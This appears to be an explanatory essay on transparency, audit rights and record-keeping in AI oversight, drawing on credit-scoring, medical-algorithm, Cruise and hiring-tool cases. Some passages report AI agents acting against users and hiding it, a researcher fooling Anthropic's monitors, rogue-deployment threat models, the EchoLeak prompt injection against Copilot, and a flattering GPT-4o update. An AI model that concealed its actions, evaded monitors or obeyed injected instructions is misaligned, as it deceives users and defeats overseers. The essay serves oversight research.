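# Transparency in AI oversight, and the right to audit an AI system after something goes wrong

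## What transparency means in AI oversight, and who holds the information

In AI oversight, transparency means making information about an AI system available to people outside the team that runs it, such as the public, regulators, auditors or people the system affects. Those who have to check a system rarely built it or operate it, so they depend on what others let them see. Developers and deployers hold most of this information. A developer, which EU law calls a provider, builds the model or system. A deployer uses it in its own work, often without having built any of it. An evaluator is a person or body, inside or outside those organisations, that tests or assesses the system.

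An Austrian dispute over a phone contract shows how much it can take to check an automated decision. A mobile operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a bad risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist credit assessment company, yet the score the company disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing. According to the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the City of Vienna refused on the ground that the company had told her enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling.

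A regulator checking whether the refusal was an error would have to distinguish several possible causes. Dun & Bradstreet might have held wrong data about CK, or miscalculated from correct data. It might have sent the operator a different score from the one it showed her. The operator might have set its minimum so high that even a good score failed.

An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court listed what the scoring company would have to disclose: the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The list also included the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answers. These disclosures concern only the score, but Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) point out in *Explaining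 credit scores* that CK faced two automated decisions, the score and then the refusal, and that the refusal was not part of the proceedings. The refusal arguably followed from a preset threshold. To examine it, a regulator would also need the operator's threshold and the message in which the score arrived.

### Who the information is for

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles CK to the explanation she wanted. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms that let her understand and contest the result. A bare formula or a description of every computing step does not satisfy this duty, because a layperson could not follow either. The Court suggested that a company might instead say how much the outcome would have changed if the personal data had been different. Langenbucher and Bauer object that one model can yield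 many such what-if examples, and that only the company can generate them, so it can pick the ones that make its decisions look good. An affected person can use an explanation to contest a decision, but she has little means of checking whether the explanation is true.

Public disclosure reaches the most people, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call it the gold standard. They also see two risks: people whom a system judges may use the details to obtain results they do not deserve, and competitors may copy the design. Publishing a system's error rates and how its decisions are distributed across social groups carries neither risk, so they would have companies publish both. These figures can show that a scoring model fails one group more often than another, but they cannot establish what happened to CK. Publication also achieves little if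 nobody can use the information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares full disclosure of AI training data to privacy policies, which overwhelm the consumers they are meant for. Journalists, academics and nonprofits have to translate such material, and consumers can put pressure on a developer only if they have an alternative.

Regulators can see more information than others because they must keep it confidential. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), if Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale named this arrangement "qualified transparency", in which a trusted body gets full access under a duty of confidentiality. Söderlund (2025), in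 *High-risk AI transparency?*, finds the same arrangement in the EU AI Act, which gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, and requires them to protect trade secrets and source code.

When only the regulator sees the information, the public has to take its word. Söderlund retells Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which examined whether Google had manipulated search results in favour of its own services. The agency closed the case after an internal recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. Outsiders could not tell whether it did so because the evidence was weak or because suing was politically difficult.

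Independent auditors are intermediaries between the regulator and the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they examine model internals, training processes and governance records, interview staff, and then publish conclusions that others can rely on. The published version may be redacted, usually at the company's request. An auditor needs expertise in both data science and the field where the system operates. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries also have their own interests, and the first concern is who pays them.

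### Where the evidence sits

The material an investigation draws on is scattered. Some of it is in logs, which a system creates automatically as it runs to record inputs, outputs, actions and times. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, leave a fuller record in transcripts, which contain their instructions, written reasoning, actions and results.

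| Evidence | What an investigator can learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The system's purpose, design, test results and known limits | The developer; the deployer receives a part and keeps its own contracts and risk assessments |
| Logs | What went in, what came out, and when | Whoever runs each component: often the developer for the model, the deployer for the application around it |
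| Transcripts | The steps by which an agent reached a result | The company that runs the agent |
| Settings | The thresholds, standing instructions and software versions in force at the time | Each company, for its own part |
| The model itself | How the system behaves when someone reruns the case | The developer, sometimes on a cloud company's machines |
| Training data | Which people and situations the model learned from | The developer and its data suppliers |
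| Staff | What people knew, and why they chose as they did | Every company in the chain |
| The outcome | The decision, the harm and the person's true circumstances | The affected person |

The chain in CK's case had two companies, but many chains are longer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-proctoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A student wrongly flagged by such software deals with the university, which deals with the proctoring firm, which sends images to Amazon and receives an answer. If the facial recognition performs badly on some group of people, every product built on it inherits the fault. Firms further down the chain may notice only that something odd has happened, and struggle to work out where it began. The paper calls the limit of what any one company can see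 along the chain the "accountability horizon".

Several companies in a supply chain can each add to a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives along with the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each company sees only what it contributed, even though the combined instructions determine how the model behaves. A deployer that discloses all its settings in good faith may therefore provide only part of the instructions.

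According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training text, EU law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on it which tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence, and some information about where its training data came from and how it was prepared. This information helps a company build a product, but it does not include the logs from a particular day. Investigators may first have to find out which companies were involved, because the documentation of these business relationships is underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and the path that data takes can change from one use to the next, as Cobbe and colleagues observe.

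### The information gap

A developer knows which data it trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but outsiders often know none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an information asymmetry and acknowledges that companies have some legitimate reasons for it, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. The gap is widest for systems that a developer uses only in-house. Users complain about public products and outside researchers study them whether or not the company cooperates, but a regulator may not know that an internal system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts such as a model's capabilities and training compute to establish that the law covers it, but has no power to demand those facts until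 it has done so.

Sellers can escape market pressure to disclose information about their products. Economists argue that sellers of good products will disclose and buyers will assume the worst of the others, so nearly every seller should eventually have to disclose. But *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes how sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make products too complex for buyers to compare. An AI company, for example, can advertise a favourable benchmark and say little about where the system fails. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers on what they publish, found them most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Information about use and impact matters most after an incident. The five scored companies that belong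 to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked near the middle. The index suggests that big companies avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. In this sense, companies and public bodies that make consequential decisions with AI are agents of the public, and secrecy can hide careless design as well as trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would first have to produce its error rates. If these were lopsided, or much worse for one group, the company would have to justify them or disclose more. A company with no error rates would already have failed a minimum standard. This is a legal argument about incentives, and it does not measure how often companies invoke secrecy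 in bad faith. But opacity can hinder oversight even without bad faith. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) that several federal regulators had named opacity as an obstacle to judging whether automated systems are fair and lawful.

### Before release, in use and after an incident

Before release, a developer or an outside evaluator tests whether a system meets a standard. Söderlund notes that the AI Act relies mostly on the developer's own assessment for high-risk systems. Once the system is in use, a supervisor can request documents, inspect premises and monitor the market.

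An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. In a near miss, serious harm could have followed but did not, as when a nurse catches a wrong dose that hospital software has recommended. The AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report. A post-incident audit examines what the system did, why it did it and whether the fix works. An audit right is a legal or contractual entitlement to the records, system access and testimony that the audit needs. System access can range from querying the system to inspecting the model's internals.

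Later audits are still needed after a good pre-release test, partly because the system changes. Developers adjust models, deployers adjust the software around them, and users find new uses. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. Some faults also arise only when components from several companies are combined. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the interaction of technologies may create a risk that no single supplier created, and that this risk may surface only when the final user uses the system.

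Even if nothing changed, a test and an audit would answer different questions. A test estimates how often a system goes wrong across many cases. If a credit model is right 98 times in 100, we cannot tell from that figure whether CK's case is one of the other two, or whether something went wrong with her score between the scoring company and the operator. But an audit begins when somebody may already have suffered harm. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that leaving external audits until after deployment can delay repairs while harmful effects spread.

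### Explaining a system and reviewing its use

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes "reviewability", in which an organisation keeps records at every stage, from commissioning and model building to individual decisions and later investigation, so that an outsider can reconstruct and assess the whole process. Much other research on opaque AI has tried to make models explainable, so that a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. The paper argues that this focus on the model is often misplaced, because problems frequently start outside it, in the purpose for which an organisation bought it or in false assumptions about how staff would use it.

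The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision asks whether the process was lawful, for example whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. It generally does not ask whether the outcome was right, and officials have no general duty to give reasons. In the same way, someone reviewing a credit score could examine which factors the designers selected, what training data they used, what the system received about the customer and what a human did with the output, largely without understanding the model's mathematics.

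CK's case shows the difference. The court expert's list would explain the formula. A dated log of the score Dun & Bradstreet sent and the score the operator received would show whether they were the same. A system can be explainable without keeping such a log, and a well-documented process can use a model that no one can explain. Verma and colleagues therefore define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain its model, and they count documentation and access to logs among its conditions.

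Recording everything invades privacy and can make the relevant facts hard to find, so Cobbe and colleagues ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review them. Incomplete records can also mislead investigators. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a hospital whose records omit a change of model in a diagnostic tool. The regulator might then order safeguards that do not fit the model in use.

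Some gaps in the record are unintentional. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who build and run a system do not think to record what a reviewer will later need. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers, often working on several projects at once, regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Even a regulator with full legal access to such a company can be unable to learn which version of the system made a decision, because nobody recorded it.

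## How access to inside information has exposed errors

If oversight depends on transparency, investigators with better access should find faults that others missed. This claim can be tested against several well-documented cases. The cases are famous partly because investigators found something, so they show what each kind of access made possible but are weak evidence of how often access exposes faults.

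### Access through a hospital

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such product at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance data behind the scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs. They also knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

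The cause was the choice of what to predict. A score is calibrated for an outcome Y if people with the same score R have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The developer had chosen the next year's medical costs as the outcome to predict, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor with only the scores and the costs would therefore have passed the algorithm. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of costs understated how ill Black patients were, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' bias all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

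To estimate the effect, the researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors also saw the scores of patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 26.9% if the hospital had picked the people with the worst predicted health at each level of risk.

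The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished. The developer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer together changed the target from cost to a mix of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At publication, they still only hoped to build such changes into a future version. The paper named neither the algorithm nor its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, so other hospitals could not tell from it whether they used the same product.

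Hospital records also allowed researchers at the University of Michigan to check the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model scores each patient every 15 minutes so that staff can treat it early. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues compared the scores with actual cases of sepsis across 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, was 0.63. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and random guessing would give 0.5. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. It identified only 183 sepsis patients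 who had not received antibiotics in time.

The gap came largely from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Such a model predicts the cases that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise them. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition instead. Because the hospital's records showed when treatment began, they could also remove scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

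These results apply to the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The right threshold also differed widely, from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply adopt another's threshold. AUCs for the original model had varied even more, from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan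 study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

In both cases, a customer provided the useful access. The researchers needed individual scores linked to what later happened to the patients, and only the hospital held both. They did not need the developer's source code.

### Access through official investigations

Inside access can also clear a company, as it did Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions for the Apple Card. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry and reviewed thousands of pages of records, written responses, interviews with applicants and witnesses, and lending data on roughly 400,000 New Yorkers, Banking Dive reported.

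In March 2021 the department announced that it had found no unlawful discrimination and that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. The bank also told the department which factors it used, including credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and these appeared consistent with its lending policy, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). To explain some of the complaints, the department said that authorised users of a spouse's accounts may wrongly assume they have the same credit profile as the spouse. Hansson knew two credit limits and a few facts about one household, but he had no way to compare them with other applications.

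The department compared people with similar credit characteristics and took those characteristics as given, so its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that credit scores predict outcomes related to income and therefore carry over disparities in pay and employment. A lender can treat people with equal incomes equally and still offer less credit to a group that earns less.

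The department did criticise Goldman's customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, and the companies dropped a rule that made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms. Another regulator, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), looked into different questions and found other faults. In October 2024 it ordered Goldman to pay $19.8 million to consumers and a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024) describes violations involving the handling of disputed transactions and misleading statements about instalment plans, but makes no finding of biased lending.

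Regulators have less evidence to work with when a company gives them an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then began pulling over with her still beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024), Cruise employees described the crash on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging, and technical trouble kept the relevant part of their video from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted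 the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct its account, even in another report ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It complained that it had learned only from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, according to notes by Luu on the investigation that followed. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to findings that Cruise published in January 2024. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the car had tracked the pedestrian correctly but then classified the impact as a side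 collision, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car had also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. A bystander's film could have shown the dragging, but not the misclassification or how many employees knew.

The company chose and paid these investigators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. The firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. In November 2024 Cruise nevertheless accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deal that deferred prosecution for three years. The firm's conclusion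 and the charge concern partly different conduct, since the firm concentrated on Cruise's oral briefings and the charge concerned its written report to NHTSA. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024) under a consent order that NHTSA said covered several incomplete reports.

### Access by agreement

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR had no legal power to demand any of this and relied on the companies' consent. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March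 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Fewer than half came from companies' private cooperation. METR found 18 in its own tests of models it had received, and companies anonymously shared 2 more. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes about a new model) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

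In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and took steps to hide what it was doing. In 5, those steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every one.

The total does not measure how often models misbehave, because METR selected the 18 cases it found most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. The total also cannot be used to rank developers, because a company raises its own count by publishing detailed accounts of its models' misconduct. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to notice or had not reported.

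The private access mattered more for judging how well the companies' safeguards worked. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that deep access and broad analysis let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In a test that nobody could have run from outside, one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once, however, if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to an AI model's written reasoning.

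In return for access, METR let each company withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could also redact that information, but they had no right to approve the final report. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good working relations influenced its judgement.

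### Errors that outsiders found without cooperation

Outsiders have also exposed serious errors without help from developers or their customers. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each for gender and skin type, and submitted them to the companies' public interfaces. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

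The companies responded to the publicity by updating their products. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

An audit like this is possible only if anyone can query the system and the auditor has test cases with known answers. Face analysis met both conditions, but an outsider could not submit patients to the hospital algorithm and would not have known how ill they later became. Buolamwini and Gebru also could not establish the cause. They showed that widely used collections of face images consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, which made unbalanced training data a likely explanation, but they could not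 inspect the companies' training data.

### Disclosure that nobody checked

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates that the tool is being used. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these disclosures at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

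Employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider cannot tell whether such an employer uses no covered tool, has judged its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer whose audit produced embarrassing figures would also have a reason to decide that its tool was exempt.

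New York City could have asked companies for information about their hiring tools, but seldom did so effectively. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law on these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and three quarters of these never reached the department.

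Developers of general-purpose models publish less than they could. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the method, since the index adopted tougher indicators and added new companies. A high score means only that a developer has published the information, which may still be inaccurate. The Cruise case shows that a company can file a report on time and leave out the most important fact.

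### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known argument against relying on disclosure in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018). They challenge the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then govern it. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it cannot make an organisation change. An organisation can bury the important document among thousands of others. Code and data reveal only part of a system, because its effects also depend on its users, and this information goes out of date as the system changes. Openness can also harm people, for example by exposing vulnerable groups to surveillance. Ananny and Crawford still want investigators to look inside a system, but also to examine the relations between its software, staff and institutions.

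Several of the cases show the limits of disclosure. NHTSA had the full Cruise video within a day of the crash, yet the false written account remained uncorrected. More than 100 healthcare organisations kept the original sepsis model after researchers had published its faults. In New York, the publication of bias audits depended on employers who could exempt themselves and a department that rarely caught violations.

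The usual reply to Ananny and Crawford is that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. On this view, they have shown that oversight also needs things such as expertise and the power to impose penalties, but not that it can work without information. Looking across a system, including at the people who run it, also requires access. To learn what Cruise's staff knew and why they kept quiet, investigators had to interview them and read their messages.

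*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair. Experts can struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and cryptography may offer a substitute for disclosure. Before using a decision rule, an organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the rule but prevents the organisation from changing it undetected. The organisation can later prove mathematically that it applied that rule to a particular person, without revealing the rule.

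In CK's dispute over her phone contract, a cryptographic proof could have shown whether Dun & Bradstreet scored her by the same rule as everyone else. It would not have helped the patients Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because their hospital applied one rule consistently, but the rule predicted the wrong thing. Such a proof can establish only properties that someone has specified, and nobody had specified that equally sick patients should receive equal scores. The researchers found the problem by looking at the data.

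*Gender Shades* is the stronger counterexample to the claim that all oversight depends on transparency, because it exposed a serious fault and led to repairs without any disclosure by the companies. The claim holds much better for investigations that must establish the extent and cause of a failure.

### What outside tests leave open

A well-designed outside test can prove that a failure occurs and sometimes measure how often it occurs in the test. How often it has occurred in actual use depends on which cases the system handled, and those are in the deployer's records. Outside testers also cannot tell when a fault began unless somebody tested an earlier version.

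In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many. The nurses could see that something had changed, but there were at least two possible explanations. The pandemic might have altered the mix of patients so much that the model no longer worked properly, or the alerts might have been accurate because many more patients were seriously ill. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted alerts before and during the pandemic. Dated counts like these can show when the increase began and how large it was, but choosing between the explanations also requires data on which flagged patients turned out to have sepsis.

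Finding the cause of an error usually requires the deepest access. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method, "we can only guess" at why a disparity arises. With AI agents, it can be hard to tell from outside even what kind of failure occurred. When an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task, a user sees the same false message whether the agent made an honest mistake or cheated and concealed it. The agent's transcript, including its written reasoning, may show which happened.

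## Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Investigators can read an agent's transcript, or compare the score one company sent with the score another received, only if somebody kept those records. By the time a person complains, the developer may have replaced the model and the deployer may have changed its settings. Both therefore have to record which model and settings are in use while the system is running.

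### One decision by a simple system

Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applications. The software extracts each applicant's qualifications and work history from their CV, scores the application out of 100, and marks anything below 60 for rejection. A recruiter can overrule the software. One applicant scores 54 and receives a rejection letter.

To reconstruct that decision months later, an investigator would want the CV as the applicant sent it and the data the software extracted from it, since a misread date can turn ten years' experience into one. The investigator would also need the exact versions of the model and the software around it, the threshold and other settings in force that day, and the score. If a recruiter reviewed the application, the record should identify her and show what she saw and whether she changed anything. Each step needs a timestamp, and the last entry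 should be the decision the employer sent.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for AI recruitment software. One item is whether the log holds the full content of each step or only metadata, such as the time, model version and stage of processing. With only metadata, an investigator could prove that version 4.2 scored an application at 10:14, but not what CV text it processed. Under another item, if the software sends CVs to another company's language model, its log should include the request, the answer and that model's version. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell which company's component failed.

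### One run by an agent

An agent chooses its own steps, so there is more to record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface. Suppose the attachment was confidential, and the employee who clicked "confirm" says she never meant it to reach a journalist.

Investigators would again start with the exact model and software versions. They would need every instruction the agent received, including the standing instructions in its system prompt and the employee's request. To rerun the case, they would also need the agent's settings, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. These settings include the temperature, which controls how much the model's choice of words varies, and the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices.

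The log should hold the text of any emails, files or web pages that the agent read, and record where the text came from. Any of these could contain text that diverts the agent from its task, an attack known as prompt injection. A link to a web page is not enough, because the page may change later. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated input may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident.

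The log needs to record what the agent sent and what came back for every tool call. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. That log has good coverage because it includes the action, but poor fidelity because nobody can reconstruct the action from the entry. An entry that reads "Email sent, 10:03" has the same fault, since investigators would also need the recipient, the message, the attachment and the mail server's reply.

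The agent's written reasoning may show whether it recognized that the address was outside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers also record rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* distinguishes a logged confirmation from a permission tied to the details of the action. By clicking, the employee approved this email if the confirmation box named the recipient and the file, but if the box contained only the words "Send email?", the log cannot show what she approved.

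The agent, the chat interface and the mail server may run on different machines, so their clocks have to agree. If the employee confirmed at 10:02 and the email left at 10:03, a mail server whose clock was three minutes slow would log the email at 10:00, and the combined record would show it leaving before anyone had approved it.

### Which records point to which causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works out what investigators need by starting from three kinds of possible cause. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the software that passes information between the model, the user and the tools. Contextual factors are specific to the case, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand,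 decide or act correctly. The paper uses this term to classify errors, without assuming that agents think as people do.

| Record | Causes it helps to identify | What it could reveal about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | System | The deployer had told the agent to answer press enquiries |
| User's prompts | Contextual | The employee's request left the recipient unclear |
| Emails, web pages and other outside information | Contextual | Hidden text told the agent to send the file |
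| Scaffolding logs | System | A filter for malicious text failed to run |
| Written reasoning, responses, actions and times | All three | The agent overlooked a warning, or registered it and went ahead |
| System documentation and change logs | System | An update the week before had weakened a safeguard |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual | The mail tool had completed the address wrongly |

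Public accounts of an incident often lack most of these records. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had not stopped the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the model's written reasoning to examine this, and the change logs to judge whether the fix was adequate.

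Even good records may not show what caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had full access to its own records, but could conclude only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Some facts are not in the developer's logs, such as whether a user gave the agent access to an account or accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

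Ezell and colleagues tried their scheme on EchoLeak using only public information, so the table is a reasoned guide to what to keep, but it has not been tested on an incident with complete records.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't list specific contents for hiring software's logs. Article 12 has such a list only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

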